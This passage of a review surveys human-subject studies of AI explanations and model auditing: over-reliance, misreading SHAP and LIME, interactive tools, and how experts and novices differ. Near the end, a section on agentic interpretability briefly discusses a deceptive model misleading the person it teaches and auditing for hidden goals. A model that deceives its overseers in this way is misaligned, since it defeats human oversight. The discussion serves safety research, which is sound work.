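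The weaker judge had more room to improve. On questions that added background facts, it scored 40.5% before it saw any explanation, while the stronger judge scored 62.7%. However, 40.5% is below chance for a yes-or-no question. Unlike the volunteers, who had to guess every time, the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may reflect a greater readiness to guess.

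Explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. This tendency fell by 20 to 30 points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and GPT-4 or another language model had written the follow-up question.

AI judges are much cheaper than human participants, but these results are a reason not to replace people with them. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with the human's prediction 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Two sets of random guesses would agree about 50% of the time.

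### Whether the explanation covers the new case

An explanation cannot add much when readers already predict well, as on the questions where Hong and Roth's volunteers started at 82%. It can also add little when readers have room to improve. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, such as asking about a country's president instead of its king, the volunteers improved only from 36% to 40%.

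The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One volunteer read a model explanation that mentioned programmes giving eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, concluded that at least a few students were guaranteed lunch, and used this to predict the next answer. Another explanation said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 if all the conditions were right. When the follow-up question changed a condition, the volunteer could not tell whether the answer would change, because the explanation had not addressed that condition.

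A film review in *Evaluating Explainable AI* presented the same difficulty. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", and the model rated it negative. Anchor explained the first rating with a rule based on the single word "bittersweet", which did not apply to the altered sentence because that word was gone. Across all the methods, students who had seen explanations got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

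The students did better on "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model also rated positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" most of the positive weight and "sucks" a smaller negative weight. The altered sentence kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could infer that the rating would stay positive. Among students with LIME or prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6.

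Anchor had identified a sufficient condition for a positive rating, but the students needed to know what the rating depended on. An audit finding can omit the same kind of information. An overseer who reads that a model refuses dangerous requests when they contain certain words still doesn't know what the model will do when a user rephrases them.

### Whether people read the explanation

All of this assumes that people read what they are given. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) also assumed this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* until they looked at their data. They analysed results from 283 online participants, who judged whether university students were likely to drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Three groups also saw which facts had influenced the AI, one through coloured highlighting,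 one in a bar chart and one in text. A fourth group saw no explanation.

In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the clearly wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

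The 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Some participants may also have noticed the instruction and ignored it. Participants generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice as when it did not.

This habit saves time, and it did not seem to hurt participants' scores. Final choices made in under two seconds were 75% correct, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on harder cases. The habit is riskier when an overseer makes the same mistake as the model. Because she agrees with the model, she is least likely to read the explanation that might help her notice the mistake.

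The explanations presented the same type of information as text, a bar chart or highlighting, and the format affected how persuasive they were. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9, compared with no explanation. Highlighting had no clear effect. These estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range for text of about 2 to 22. Text was less persuasive to people with experience of AI.

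Participants did not reliably judge when to trust the AI. Across all groups, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues measured decisions made with an AI's help, so their results do not show whether participants could predict what the model would do. The results do suggest that a developer could make a finding more convincing to an overseer by writing it in sentences, without giving the overseer better grounds for accepting it.

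### Describing a model and predicting it

A reader might be able to describe how a model works and still predict it badly. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the explanations for an AI agent that plays a larger form of noughts and crosses. For each square, the agent subtracts its estimated chance of losing from its estimated chance of winning, and it uses the results to choose its move. The 69 participants had no background in AI. Both versions had charts of the agent's scores, and the revised version added exact percentages and a list of the five squares that had scored highest on the agent's previous move.

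The researchers gave participants points for correct remarks about how the agent worked and deducted points for incorrect ones. People with the revised version averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for the others. They were more likely to say, correctly, that the agent chose high-scoring squares and did not take its opponent's moves into account. But their average error in predicting the agent's next move was slightly larger, at 0.126 compared with 0.113.

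Neither difference is well established. The improvement in descriptions is statistically significant (p = 0.049) only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10, close to the 0.09 for the worse predictions.

There is firmer evidence that the new list could mislead people. Those who had it were more likely to predict one of its five squares, even though it dated from before the opponent's latest move. Predicting from the list worked when the position had not changed much. But on the ninth move of the first game, the agent chose a square that was not on the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the revised version predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original. Hamid and colleagues see this as a form of over-reliance, in which people used an explanation of one decision to predict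 another.

The saliency-map study also compared descriptions with predictions. In the model-selection task, 42% of participants with oracle maps mentioned that one model confused cars and other vehicles with trains and buses, compared with 17% of those without maps, but their choices between the models were not significantly better. In the blurring task, the maps seemed to distract people from the simple pattern that blurring did not change the model's answer if it had found no train or bus in the original image. Of the participants without maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 13% of those with standard ones. Im and colleagues caution that their sample was small.

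### Feeling that one understands

In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, people who saw only predictions felt they understood the model about as well as people with SHAP plots did, but they scored much worse on the test. The researchers suggest that people assume a model reasons as they do. Confidence figures without plots seem to have made people more cautious, since the groups that received them rated their understanding lower than the group with plots did.

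In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, students' ratings of explanations were not a reliable guide to prediction accuracy. Students gave some of their highest ratings to the composite explanations, which did not clearly improve their predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship.

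More recent work with language models often leaves this problem unsolved because it measures only how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw each of seven explanation plots twice, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. With the text, their average rating of their own understanding rose for every plot, by 0.19 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. They spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have read quickly, or read the text instead of studying the plot.

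The study's statistical analysis links nearly all of the accompanying rise in trust to the rise in felt understanding. The wording of the text may also have raised trust. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board included the claim that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. After reading that, a participant could reasonably trust the system more even if they understood the heatmap no better. Participants did not have to predict what any of the seven models would do, so it is unclear whether the text taught them anything about the models.

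## Experiments in which people question, test or build explanations

When people skim or misapply explanations, one remedy is to give them something to do besides reading. Researchers have tried controls that filter an explanation, chatbots that answer questions about it, and tasks in which people test the model themselves. Only the third is active construction, though papers often call all three "active". With controls and chatbots, the tool usually still supplies the explanation.

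People may do better with an interactive tool than with a fixed chart because they think harder, or just because they see more information or spend longer on the task. Few of these experiments can separate these causes.

### Giving people controls

Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues summarize two relevant experiments in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022). In the first, reported in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019), 199 participants tried to understand an algorithm through four different interfaces. Interactive explanations improved their understanding but took more time. The second, by Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2015), had 77 participants and tested "explanatory debugging", in which a system explains its predictions and the user corrects it. People who used it understood the system about 50% better than people who used an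 ordinary black-box version. The comparison group had no explanations, so the explanations alone may have produced the gain.

A later experiment kept the explanations the same and added only user control. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, recruited 18 people with machine-learning expertise, mostly master's and doctoral students. Participants saw a photograph of a bird, a model's guess at the species and an explanation that matched parts of the photograph to similar training images. They accepted or rejected the guess, which was wrong half the time. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches of the photograph the model should use and see whether its answer changed. In one example, the model called a cardinal a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but identified it correctly when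 the user added the beak.

Participants made the right decision 73.6% of the time with this control and 72.7% without it, a difference well within chance. The results with the control depended heavily on what the model did when people used it:

| Model's original answer | After the user chose new patches | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.2% |
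| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.4% |

When a wrong answer stayed the same after the user's changes, participants did barely better than chance, perhaps because a stable answer looked trustworthy. An auditor who rephrases a question several times and keeps getting the same reply could make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the control might help more in cluttered scenes, because the birds in these photographs were large and well centred and the model was usually already using the right part of the image. Participants also used the control only about twice per photograph.

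Some controls are also harder to use than others. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. The participants ranged from novices to experts in both machine learning and birds. They could hide less important details with a slider, hover over the image to see which part of the bird a highlight referred to, or edit features such as wing colour to see how the prediction and explanation changed. They preferred the hovering labels to both the fixed explanations and the image editing, which twelve of them found overwhelming. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between formats.

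The way people edited the images is more informative than their ratings. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying another. This is sound experimental practice, and six participants used it to work out what a confusing part of the fixed explanation meant. Although the designers had provided only menus, these participants used them to test their own ideas, which is active construction. But with six features and two options for each, changing one feature at a time reaches only six of the 63 alternatives to the original image. An auditor who works this way will miss a failure that needs two changes at once.

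### Several explanations of one prediction

Auditors often have several explanations of the same output. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) tested whether a sequence of explanations helps people detect errors. Thirty people with some training in data science, more than half of them third-year undergraduates, judged whether a model had correctly predicted acute kidney injury in 12 patients. The model was wrong about six of the patients.

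For each patient, participants first saw how much each measurement had contributed to the prediction. The next screen added a what-if curve, which shows how the prediction would change if only one measurement changed. The last screen added SHAP values and another curve. Participants answered the same question after each screen, and their accuracy rose from 52.2% to 65.8%.

Although the paper is about interactive analysis, participants only read fixed screens in a fixed order. Some of the improvement came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which counted as not correct and fell from 12.8% to 5.2% of responses. Among the remaining answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. The choice of patients may also have helped. The researchers picked the 12 cases on which three experts agreed most after seeing all the explanations, so the full set was likely to be clear in these cases. The study had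 no comparison group, so it is unclear how much participants would have improved by looking at the first screen for longer.

Giving people more explanations can also reinforce a mistake. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They saw SHAP values, what-if curves and a list of the smallest changes that would have produced a better score. They usually read each explanation correctly. But when a question went beyond what an explanation showed, they seldom said that they could not tell, and instead made up a rule to answer it.

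All nine, for example, judged a feature's importance by the shape of its what-if curve. But a steep section of the curve far from the applicant's actual value does little to explain her score. Four took a negative SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, which does not follow, as the earlier credit example showed.

Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations, which together contained the answers to every question, on one dashboard. This did not reliably correct the misreadings. One interviewee had inferred the most important features from the curves, saw that the SHAP values seemed to agree, and took this as proof of having read the curves correctly. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why their original reading was wrong.

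### Correcting what people read into an explanation

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer each question. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. For example, if someone looking at a what-if curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve varies one feature and does not measure its contribution, then shows the SHAP values. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, and the language model only interprets the question and writes the reply, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

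The researchers tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. One group saw only an explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a limited chatbot that pointed out misreadings but offered no alternative explanation, and a third group could use the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot. Six of these could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

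| | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that SHAP values could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Recognised that what-if curves could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answered correctly when SHAP values did settle the question | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Average time for the whole study | 10.1 min | 15.7 min | 16.2 min |

These gains were large and lasted at least until people had to manage without the chatbot. Scores also rose on the questions that the explanation did answer, whereas they would have fallen if the chatbot had merely taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, the test measured whether people understood the explanation, and someone can know the limits of a SHAP chart without being able to predict what the model will do next.

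It is also unclear whether the conversation was necessary. The comparison group never saw a written list of common misreadings, which might have had much of the same effect in a minute or two. Xuan and colleagues argue against listing every limitation in advance because readers would have to work out which ones apply to them. A short list would reduce that problem, and their interviews suggest which errors to include.

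The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, but the chatbot identified the mistakes and supplied the corrections. An auditor could not rely on a chatbot in the same way for a new interpretability tool, because the chatbot's designers need to know beforehand what each explanation can and cannot show.

### Editing inputs to change the model's answer

In the experiment closest to hands-on auditing, people had to change a model's prediction. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, paid 173 online workers to study models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with nearly 90% for the models, so participants could not predict a model's answer just by working out the right one.

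For each review, participants guessed the model's answer and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its answer. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not add a made-up complaint about rude staff or otherwise alter the reviewer's experience. The model's new answer appeared within seconds. This is active construction, since participants had to form an idea about what the model responded to and test it.

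Most groups also had explanations during the 20 practice reviews, but not during the 10 test reviews. LIME and integrated gradients, which traces each word's influence through the model's gradients, highlighted the words that mattered in the review on the screen. The researchers also trained a simple model to imitate the original, which was based on the language model BERT. The simple model adds up a fixed weight for each word, and it agreed with the original on 88% of about 13,700 other reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to these weights. Another saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

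| Help during practice | Guessed the model's answer | Switched its answer in practice | Switched its answer in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

In the test, only the group with word lists did significantly better than the group without help. Unlike words highlighted in one review, a word list can also be used on the next. About one in five of this group's edits used a word from the lists, even in the test, when people had to remember the words.

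The same people were no better at guessing the model's answer. Arora and colleagues suggest that a person can know several words that push the model one way without knowing how all the words in a review add up. A few strong words are enough to switch an answer, but predicting it requires weighing the whole text. An auditor might therefore be good at finding failures but unable to tell an operator how often they will occur.

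For auditors, the practice results may matter more than the test results, because auditors normally have their tools while they work. Integrated gradients helped people during practice, but the benefit disappeared in the test, when they no longer had the highlighting. The contrast was sharper for a separate model that simply added up word weights. Highlighting those weights raised the share of switched answers from 8.2% to 36.7% in practice, but in the test the share was 16.0%, compared with 15.0% without help. People used this explanation successfully but learned little from it that they could apply on their own.

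The study suggests that freedom to test a model is not enough. Participants saw the model's responses to about 225 different texts on average, yet those without explanations guessed its answers only slightly better than chance, perhaps because they had too few good ideas about what to try. The study does not show that testing a model works better than reading about it, because every group could edit the texts.

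### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A simpler way to make people think is to have them answer before the AI does. Zana Buçinca and colleagues called such measures "cognitive forcing" in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and explanation from the start, although people liked them less. People who answer first construct their own answer to the task rather than an explanation of the model.

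Another approach is to show the explanation without a recommendation, so that people have to use the explanation to reach an answer. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) found that people who received both did not get better at the task, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. But people did learn in studies that gave them only explanations, as Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) write in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*.

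The 2025 paper tested whether a better explanation could teach people even when it came with a recommendation. In an online experiment, 628 adults chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone. A one-sided explanation gave reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the one a layperson would probably have made, for example by saying that running would help a character lose more weight than Pilates would. In one group, participants chose first, and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice.

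| Help with the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned most from reading an explanation that included a contrast with a likely choice. They scored 8 percentage points higher than people given one-sided explanations, a statistically significant difference but less than half a question on a five-question test. People who decided first did not score significantly differently from either group. This is weak evidence against the idea that people learn because they produce an answer. The differences between groups were small, and the skill tested was choosing exercises, not predicting an AI.

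Deciding first did not reduce over-reliance either, contrary to the 2021 result. Buçinca and colleagues think an explanation aimed at a person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Those who decided first also felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who read the contrast with a likely choice. Across the groups with AI help, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

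### Evidence for and against the auditor's own hypothesis

Tim Miller (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which would not make recommendations. The user puts forward a hypothesis, and the system responds with evidence for and against it. She can then revise the hypothesis or try another before drawing her own conclusion.

There is a good case for using evaluative tools in auditing. People can stop thinking once they have a recommendation, but a hypothesis gives them a reason to examine the evidence. One-sided explanations also omit the evidence against them, and people readily seek confirmation, as the interviewees did when they treated agreement between two charts as proof. Auditors usually begin with a suspicion anyway. The auditor who blamed Gemma's `randomNum` error on weak arithmetic felt confirmed when the error persisted after her renaming. An evaluative tool would also report that the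 error nearly vanished with neutral names, which she had no reason to test.

The main difficulty, which that example also shows, is that either the tool or the auditor has to choose the tests, such as which neutral names to try. A tool that chooses them largely determines which conclusions the auditor can reach, and she may not notice what it left out. If she chooses them herself, she again depends on her own ideas. The proposal also does little for someone whose hypotheses all miss the real cause.

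In the experiments on contrastive explanations, people who had committed to an answer and then received an argument against it followed wrong advice as often as everyone else. An evaluative tool would give both sides, which might help, but fluent but false evidence could still persuade an auditor. People also tend to dislike receiving an AI's critique after they have decided. In a newer version cited by Buçinca and colleagues, users refine their hypotheses as they go, which seems to avoid this problem. Researchers have since tried evaluative AI on medical decisions with experts and novices.

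### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help its user understand it through conversation. The model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and might offer a clarification she did not ask for or suggest something to explore. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which analyse the model's internals without its cooperation.

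Kim and colleagues argue that the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess what the reader needs, and will either leave gaps or include too much detail. A good tutor finds out where the student is stuck and sets a task slightly beyond what she can do alone. They imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and designs puzzles to teach her a concept that no human player has yet described. They consider this work somewhat urgent because models are still mostly cooperative and humans can still understand most of what they have learned, and people may never catch up if they wait until neither is true.

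In a conversation of this kind, a user who only asks questions and accepts the answers is engaged in interactive use, as the chatbot users were. Her part becomes active construction if the model sets her puzzles or asks her to predict its behaviour.

Kim and colleagues themselves raise one of the most serious objections to their approach, that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching. They therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work such as auditing for hidden goals. As a partial answer, they propose questioning the model while researchers alter its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A model that lies would then have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers can observe. This requires white-box access, which most outside auditors do not have, and even an honest model might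 give a false account of itself.

For an audit, reproducibility may be the harder problem. Each conversation depends on the user's replies, and small differences in wording can change its course. Two auditors who question the same model may reach different findings, and a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the model or the conversation caused the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a summary that others can check, but people who only read the summary would miss whatever the dialogue had added for the original auditor. A record of the auditor's predictions and tests would be more useful to a reviewer, who could repeat them.

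They also suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for human users in evaluations, but insist that results on the final task remain critical. Hong and Roth's findings suggest caution about such stand-ins, since their AI judge was a poor guide to what people would predict. The paper proposing the stand-ins uses hypothetical examples and does not report an experiment showing that people learn more from such a conversation than from a good written explanation.

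### The cost in time and the missing comparison

Questioning and testing take time that auditors could spend on other cases. In the hotel study, participants needed about 90 minutes for 30 short reviews, or three minutes each. At that rate, the operator in the earlier example would need 20 hours to review a day's 400 flagged conversations, and coding transcripts are much longer than hotel reviews. Reading can also be slow. The kidney-injury questionnaire was designed to take about 45 minutes for 12 patients, or nearly four minutes each.

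Tests of AI agents could take even longer. A model responds to an edited hotel review almost at once, but an agent may plan and act for hours. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that small early errors can spread through an agent's later steps. An auditor who edits the first instruction may therefore get a completely different run, and would have to run both versions several times to learn what effect her edit had.

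People with the full Explanation Navigator spent six minutes (60%) longer on the study than those who only read, so some of their improvement might have come from longer exposure to the explanations. Unlike Chi and colleagues' 1994 experiment on self-explanation, the study did not try to equalise the time the groups spent.

None of these experiments randomly assigned working auditors to either read an explanation or build one. The closest comparison is between people choosing exercises who read a contrast straight away and those who had to decide first, and there was no clear difference between them. A trial with auditors would need to give both groups the same model, access and number of hours, then score their predictions on cases neither group had seen. The readers could use any time they saved to examine more cases, as they would in a real audit.

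## Comparisons of experts and novices

The result of any trial that compared reading explanations with constructing them may depend on what the auditors already know, so researchers would have to choose the auditors carefully. Research on learning suggests that novices gain more from finished explanations and experts from constructing their own. Several studies have compared how experts and novices use explanations of AI systems, but their definitions of expertise differ, and many of the studies are small.

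### Three kinds of expertise

A person can know about machine learning, the subject of the model's decisions, or the explanation tool, but few auditors know about all three. Suppose a hospital wants to audit a model that detects fractures in X-rays. A machine-learning engineer knows that such a model may respond to marks left by a particular scanner instead of to the bone. A radiologist can see whether there is a fracture. Someone who has worked with saliency maps knows that a highlighted region is not proof that the model detected a fracture there.

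An auditor who knows the subject can notice that an output is wrong, even without an explanation. Knowing machine learning helps her think of possible causes, and knowing the tool helps her avoid misreading the evidence. Natural-language autoencoders are so new that hardly anyone outside their developer, however senior, has much experience with them.

### Data scientists and SHAP

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Their work in machine learning had evidently not taught them to use the tools correctly.

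In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), including Kaur, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore passenger records from the Titanic and a model that predicted who survived. Participants had a tutorial on SHAP and some SHAP plots, could write their own code, and thought aloud as they worked. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

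The researchers used an AI literacy test and an interview to classify people as experts or novices. In a first round of recruitment, 400 people scored highly on the test, but interviews showed that most of those who took part knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The final 23 participants were all between 21 and 30, and 21 of them had a postgraduate degree. The novices were therefore something like junior data scientists, and none of the experts can have had decades of practice.

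Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. The gap of 6.7 percentage points is two-thirds of one question. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance from one sample to another, follows from the standard deviations (16.4 and 17.3) and the sizes of the two groups:

**√(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 percentage points**

The novices' lead is about one standard error, so it does not show a difference in ability. If experts and novices were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about a third of such studies. The results are compatible with anything from an 8-point lead for experts to a 21-point lead for novices. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to their closer reading of the plots, but the lead may not be real. Both groups' confidence was roughly 6 out of 7.

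Experts and novices differed more in how they worked than in their scores. Experts began by asking what the data were for and formed hypotheses, such as that a passenger's cabin was related to ticket class. They tested these with their own charts or code and used SHAP mainly as an extra check. Novices moved quickly to the model's predictions and the SHAP plots and based their explanations on them. One said that passengers with expensive tickets survived because they probably had more lifeboats. Another remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when in fact women were, and thought that the prediction for one passenger confirmed it.

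Experts were more sceptical, but their doubts were often mistaken. One could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope and did not want to base decisions on it. It is not a slope, as the earlier credit example showed. Another would have preferred a simpler plot of the passengers' ages, but that would not show how the model used age.

A more serious mistake was to blame the tool for a fault in the model, which would lead an auditor to discard a real finding. Some plots suggested that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several experts took this as a reason to distrust SHAP, and only two recognised that the plots had helped to reveal a problem in the data or the model. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the SHAP plots, so the mistake did not come from a lack of attention.

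The groups also preferred different plots. Novices liked bar plots, which show how much each feature counted, either overall or for one passenger. Experts called these too simple and preferred three denser displays: partial dependence plots, which show how the prediction changes as one feature changes; decision plots, which show how the features' contributions add up; and tables showing whether specific changes to a passenger's details would alter the prediction. Experts said these displays let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions, but complained that they were counterintuitive. Novices found the same displays cluttered and often misread them at first, but became more accurate during the session.

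These preferences fit the idea that novices need simpler material, but Naqvi and colleagues did not report whether experts answered better with the dense plots or novices answered better with the simple ones. The experts also rated their knowledge of interpretability tools higher, averaging 4.3 out of 7 compared with 2.7 for the novices. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing machine learning from the effect of knowing the tools.

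For model audits, Naqvi and colleagues suggest showing people in different roles the same explanation at different levels of detail. They also suggest that team members write down their interpretations separately before comparing them, so that experts who discount a tool don't influence novices too early. Their participants worked alone, so neither idea has been tested. The second would take an audit team little effort and would leave a record of who dismissed what.

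### The same explanation, with and without a background in AI

Training in AI can also make people overestimate an explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food, and they took identical steps but differed in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, one only announced each move, and one displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

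The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how good each available move was. They could show which move the robot rated highest, but not why. The students had already taken exams on this type of algorithm, yet few worked out what the numbers meant.

The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. Many assumed that they could use the numbers later to diagnose a fault. The online workers also found the numbers harder to understand. They ranked the robot that announced its moves higher on every measure except intelligence, on which they had no clear preference. One worker wrote that the robot with numbers seemed intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

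Ehsan and colleagues measured only impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move. Still, an auditor trained in machine learning could easily make the students' mistake with a table of feature activations. She is used to such numbers and may feel sure they will be useful before she knows what they measure.

In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) tested whether experts and novices understand some explanation formats better than others. The 66 participants rated their own knowledge of AI. By those ratings, 11 were non-experts, 32 were in the middle and 23 were experts. Everyone received a book recommendation with three explanations: a sentence naming similar books they had chosen, a graph linking books with readers in common, and a SHAP chart.

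Expertise had no significant effect on how well people understood what the system had used (p = 0.424) or on which format they preferred (p = 0.841). Overall, people understood the sentence better than the graph, though they most often ranked the graph first. The sentence's advantage was significant among experts but not among non-experts. This does not show that the two groups differed, because only a very large effect could be detected in a group of 11. Understanding was also measured crudely, by agreement with three statements about the recommendation.

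Another possibility is that people who know little about AI are easier to mislead. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 online participants rated their trust in AI explanations from 1 to 7. Most of the explanations argued persuasively for wrong answers. Participants who were not at all familiar with AI gave these misleading explanations an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.21 from those who claimed expert knowledge.

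The comparison is much weaker than the size of the study suggests. The unfamiliar group supplied only 39 ratings, including those for correct answers. Participants gave about 37 ratings each on average, so this group may have been a single person. The expert group supplied 191 ratings, about as many as five participants would give. Fan and colleagues say that these groups were too small for reliable comparisons.

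### Knowledge of the subject

Participants in the same study also said what they had based each rating on. When they cited the explanation, they trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers almost as much as explanations of right ones (4.53 and 4.59). When they cited their own knowledge, the difference was much larger (4.47 and 5.76). Selection accounts for part of this, because people would mostly cite their own knowledge when they thought they knew the answer. Still, the results suggest that a reader who has only the explanation is unlikely to notice that it supports a false conclusion.

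Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided the problem of comparing different people by testing the same participants on familiar and unfamiliar numerals. They had 96 English speakers judge a model's classifications of handwritten numerals, both the familiar digits from 0 to 9 and those of Kannada, a script from southern India. Each classification came with the three most similar images from the model's training data. Participants also saw a printed example of every numeral, so they knew roughly what each one should look like, but they lacked experience of how much handwriting can vary in Kannada before one numeral becomes another.

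| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a correct classification | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Recognised an error | 77% | 43% |
| Average time spent on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The same people were far worse at spotting errors when they did not know the subject, and they spent no longer on the cases they most often got wrong. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts. An auditor who checks a model's answers on tax law without knowing tax law may have the same problem. Similar cases from the training data will look reassuring to her whether or not the model applied the right rule.

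Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment cannot show this because every participant saw explanations. They describe an earlier experiment by Eoin Kenny and colleagues that included a group without explanations, but it tested only familiar digits. In that experiment, people who saw explanations still recognised the model's errors, but rated them as less wrong than people without explanations did. Even readers who know the subject may therefore judge a mistake more leniently when an explanation comes with it.

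In 2023, Susanne Gaube and colleagues came closer to measuring what an explanation adds at different levels of subject knowledge. They asked physicians to diagnose X-rays with the help of written advice, which was supported on some X-rays by a visual annotation. The annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists but made little difference to radiologists. All the advice was correct, however, so a physician who followed it blindly would have done as well as one who understood it. The annotations may have taught the non-radiologists where to look, or may just have persuaded them to follow the advice.

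Ford and Keane describe a 2020 study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, in which subject experts trusted a system more if they saw it succeed first than if they saw it fail first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after several errors. If auditors react the same way, an expert's opinion of a model could depend on whether a report starts with the tests the model passed or the tests it failed.

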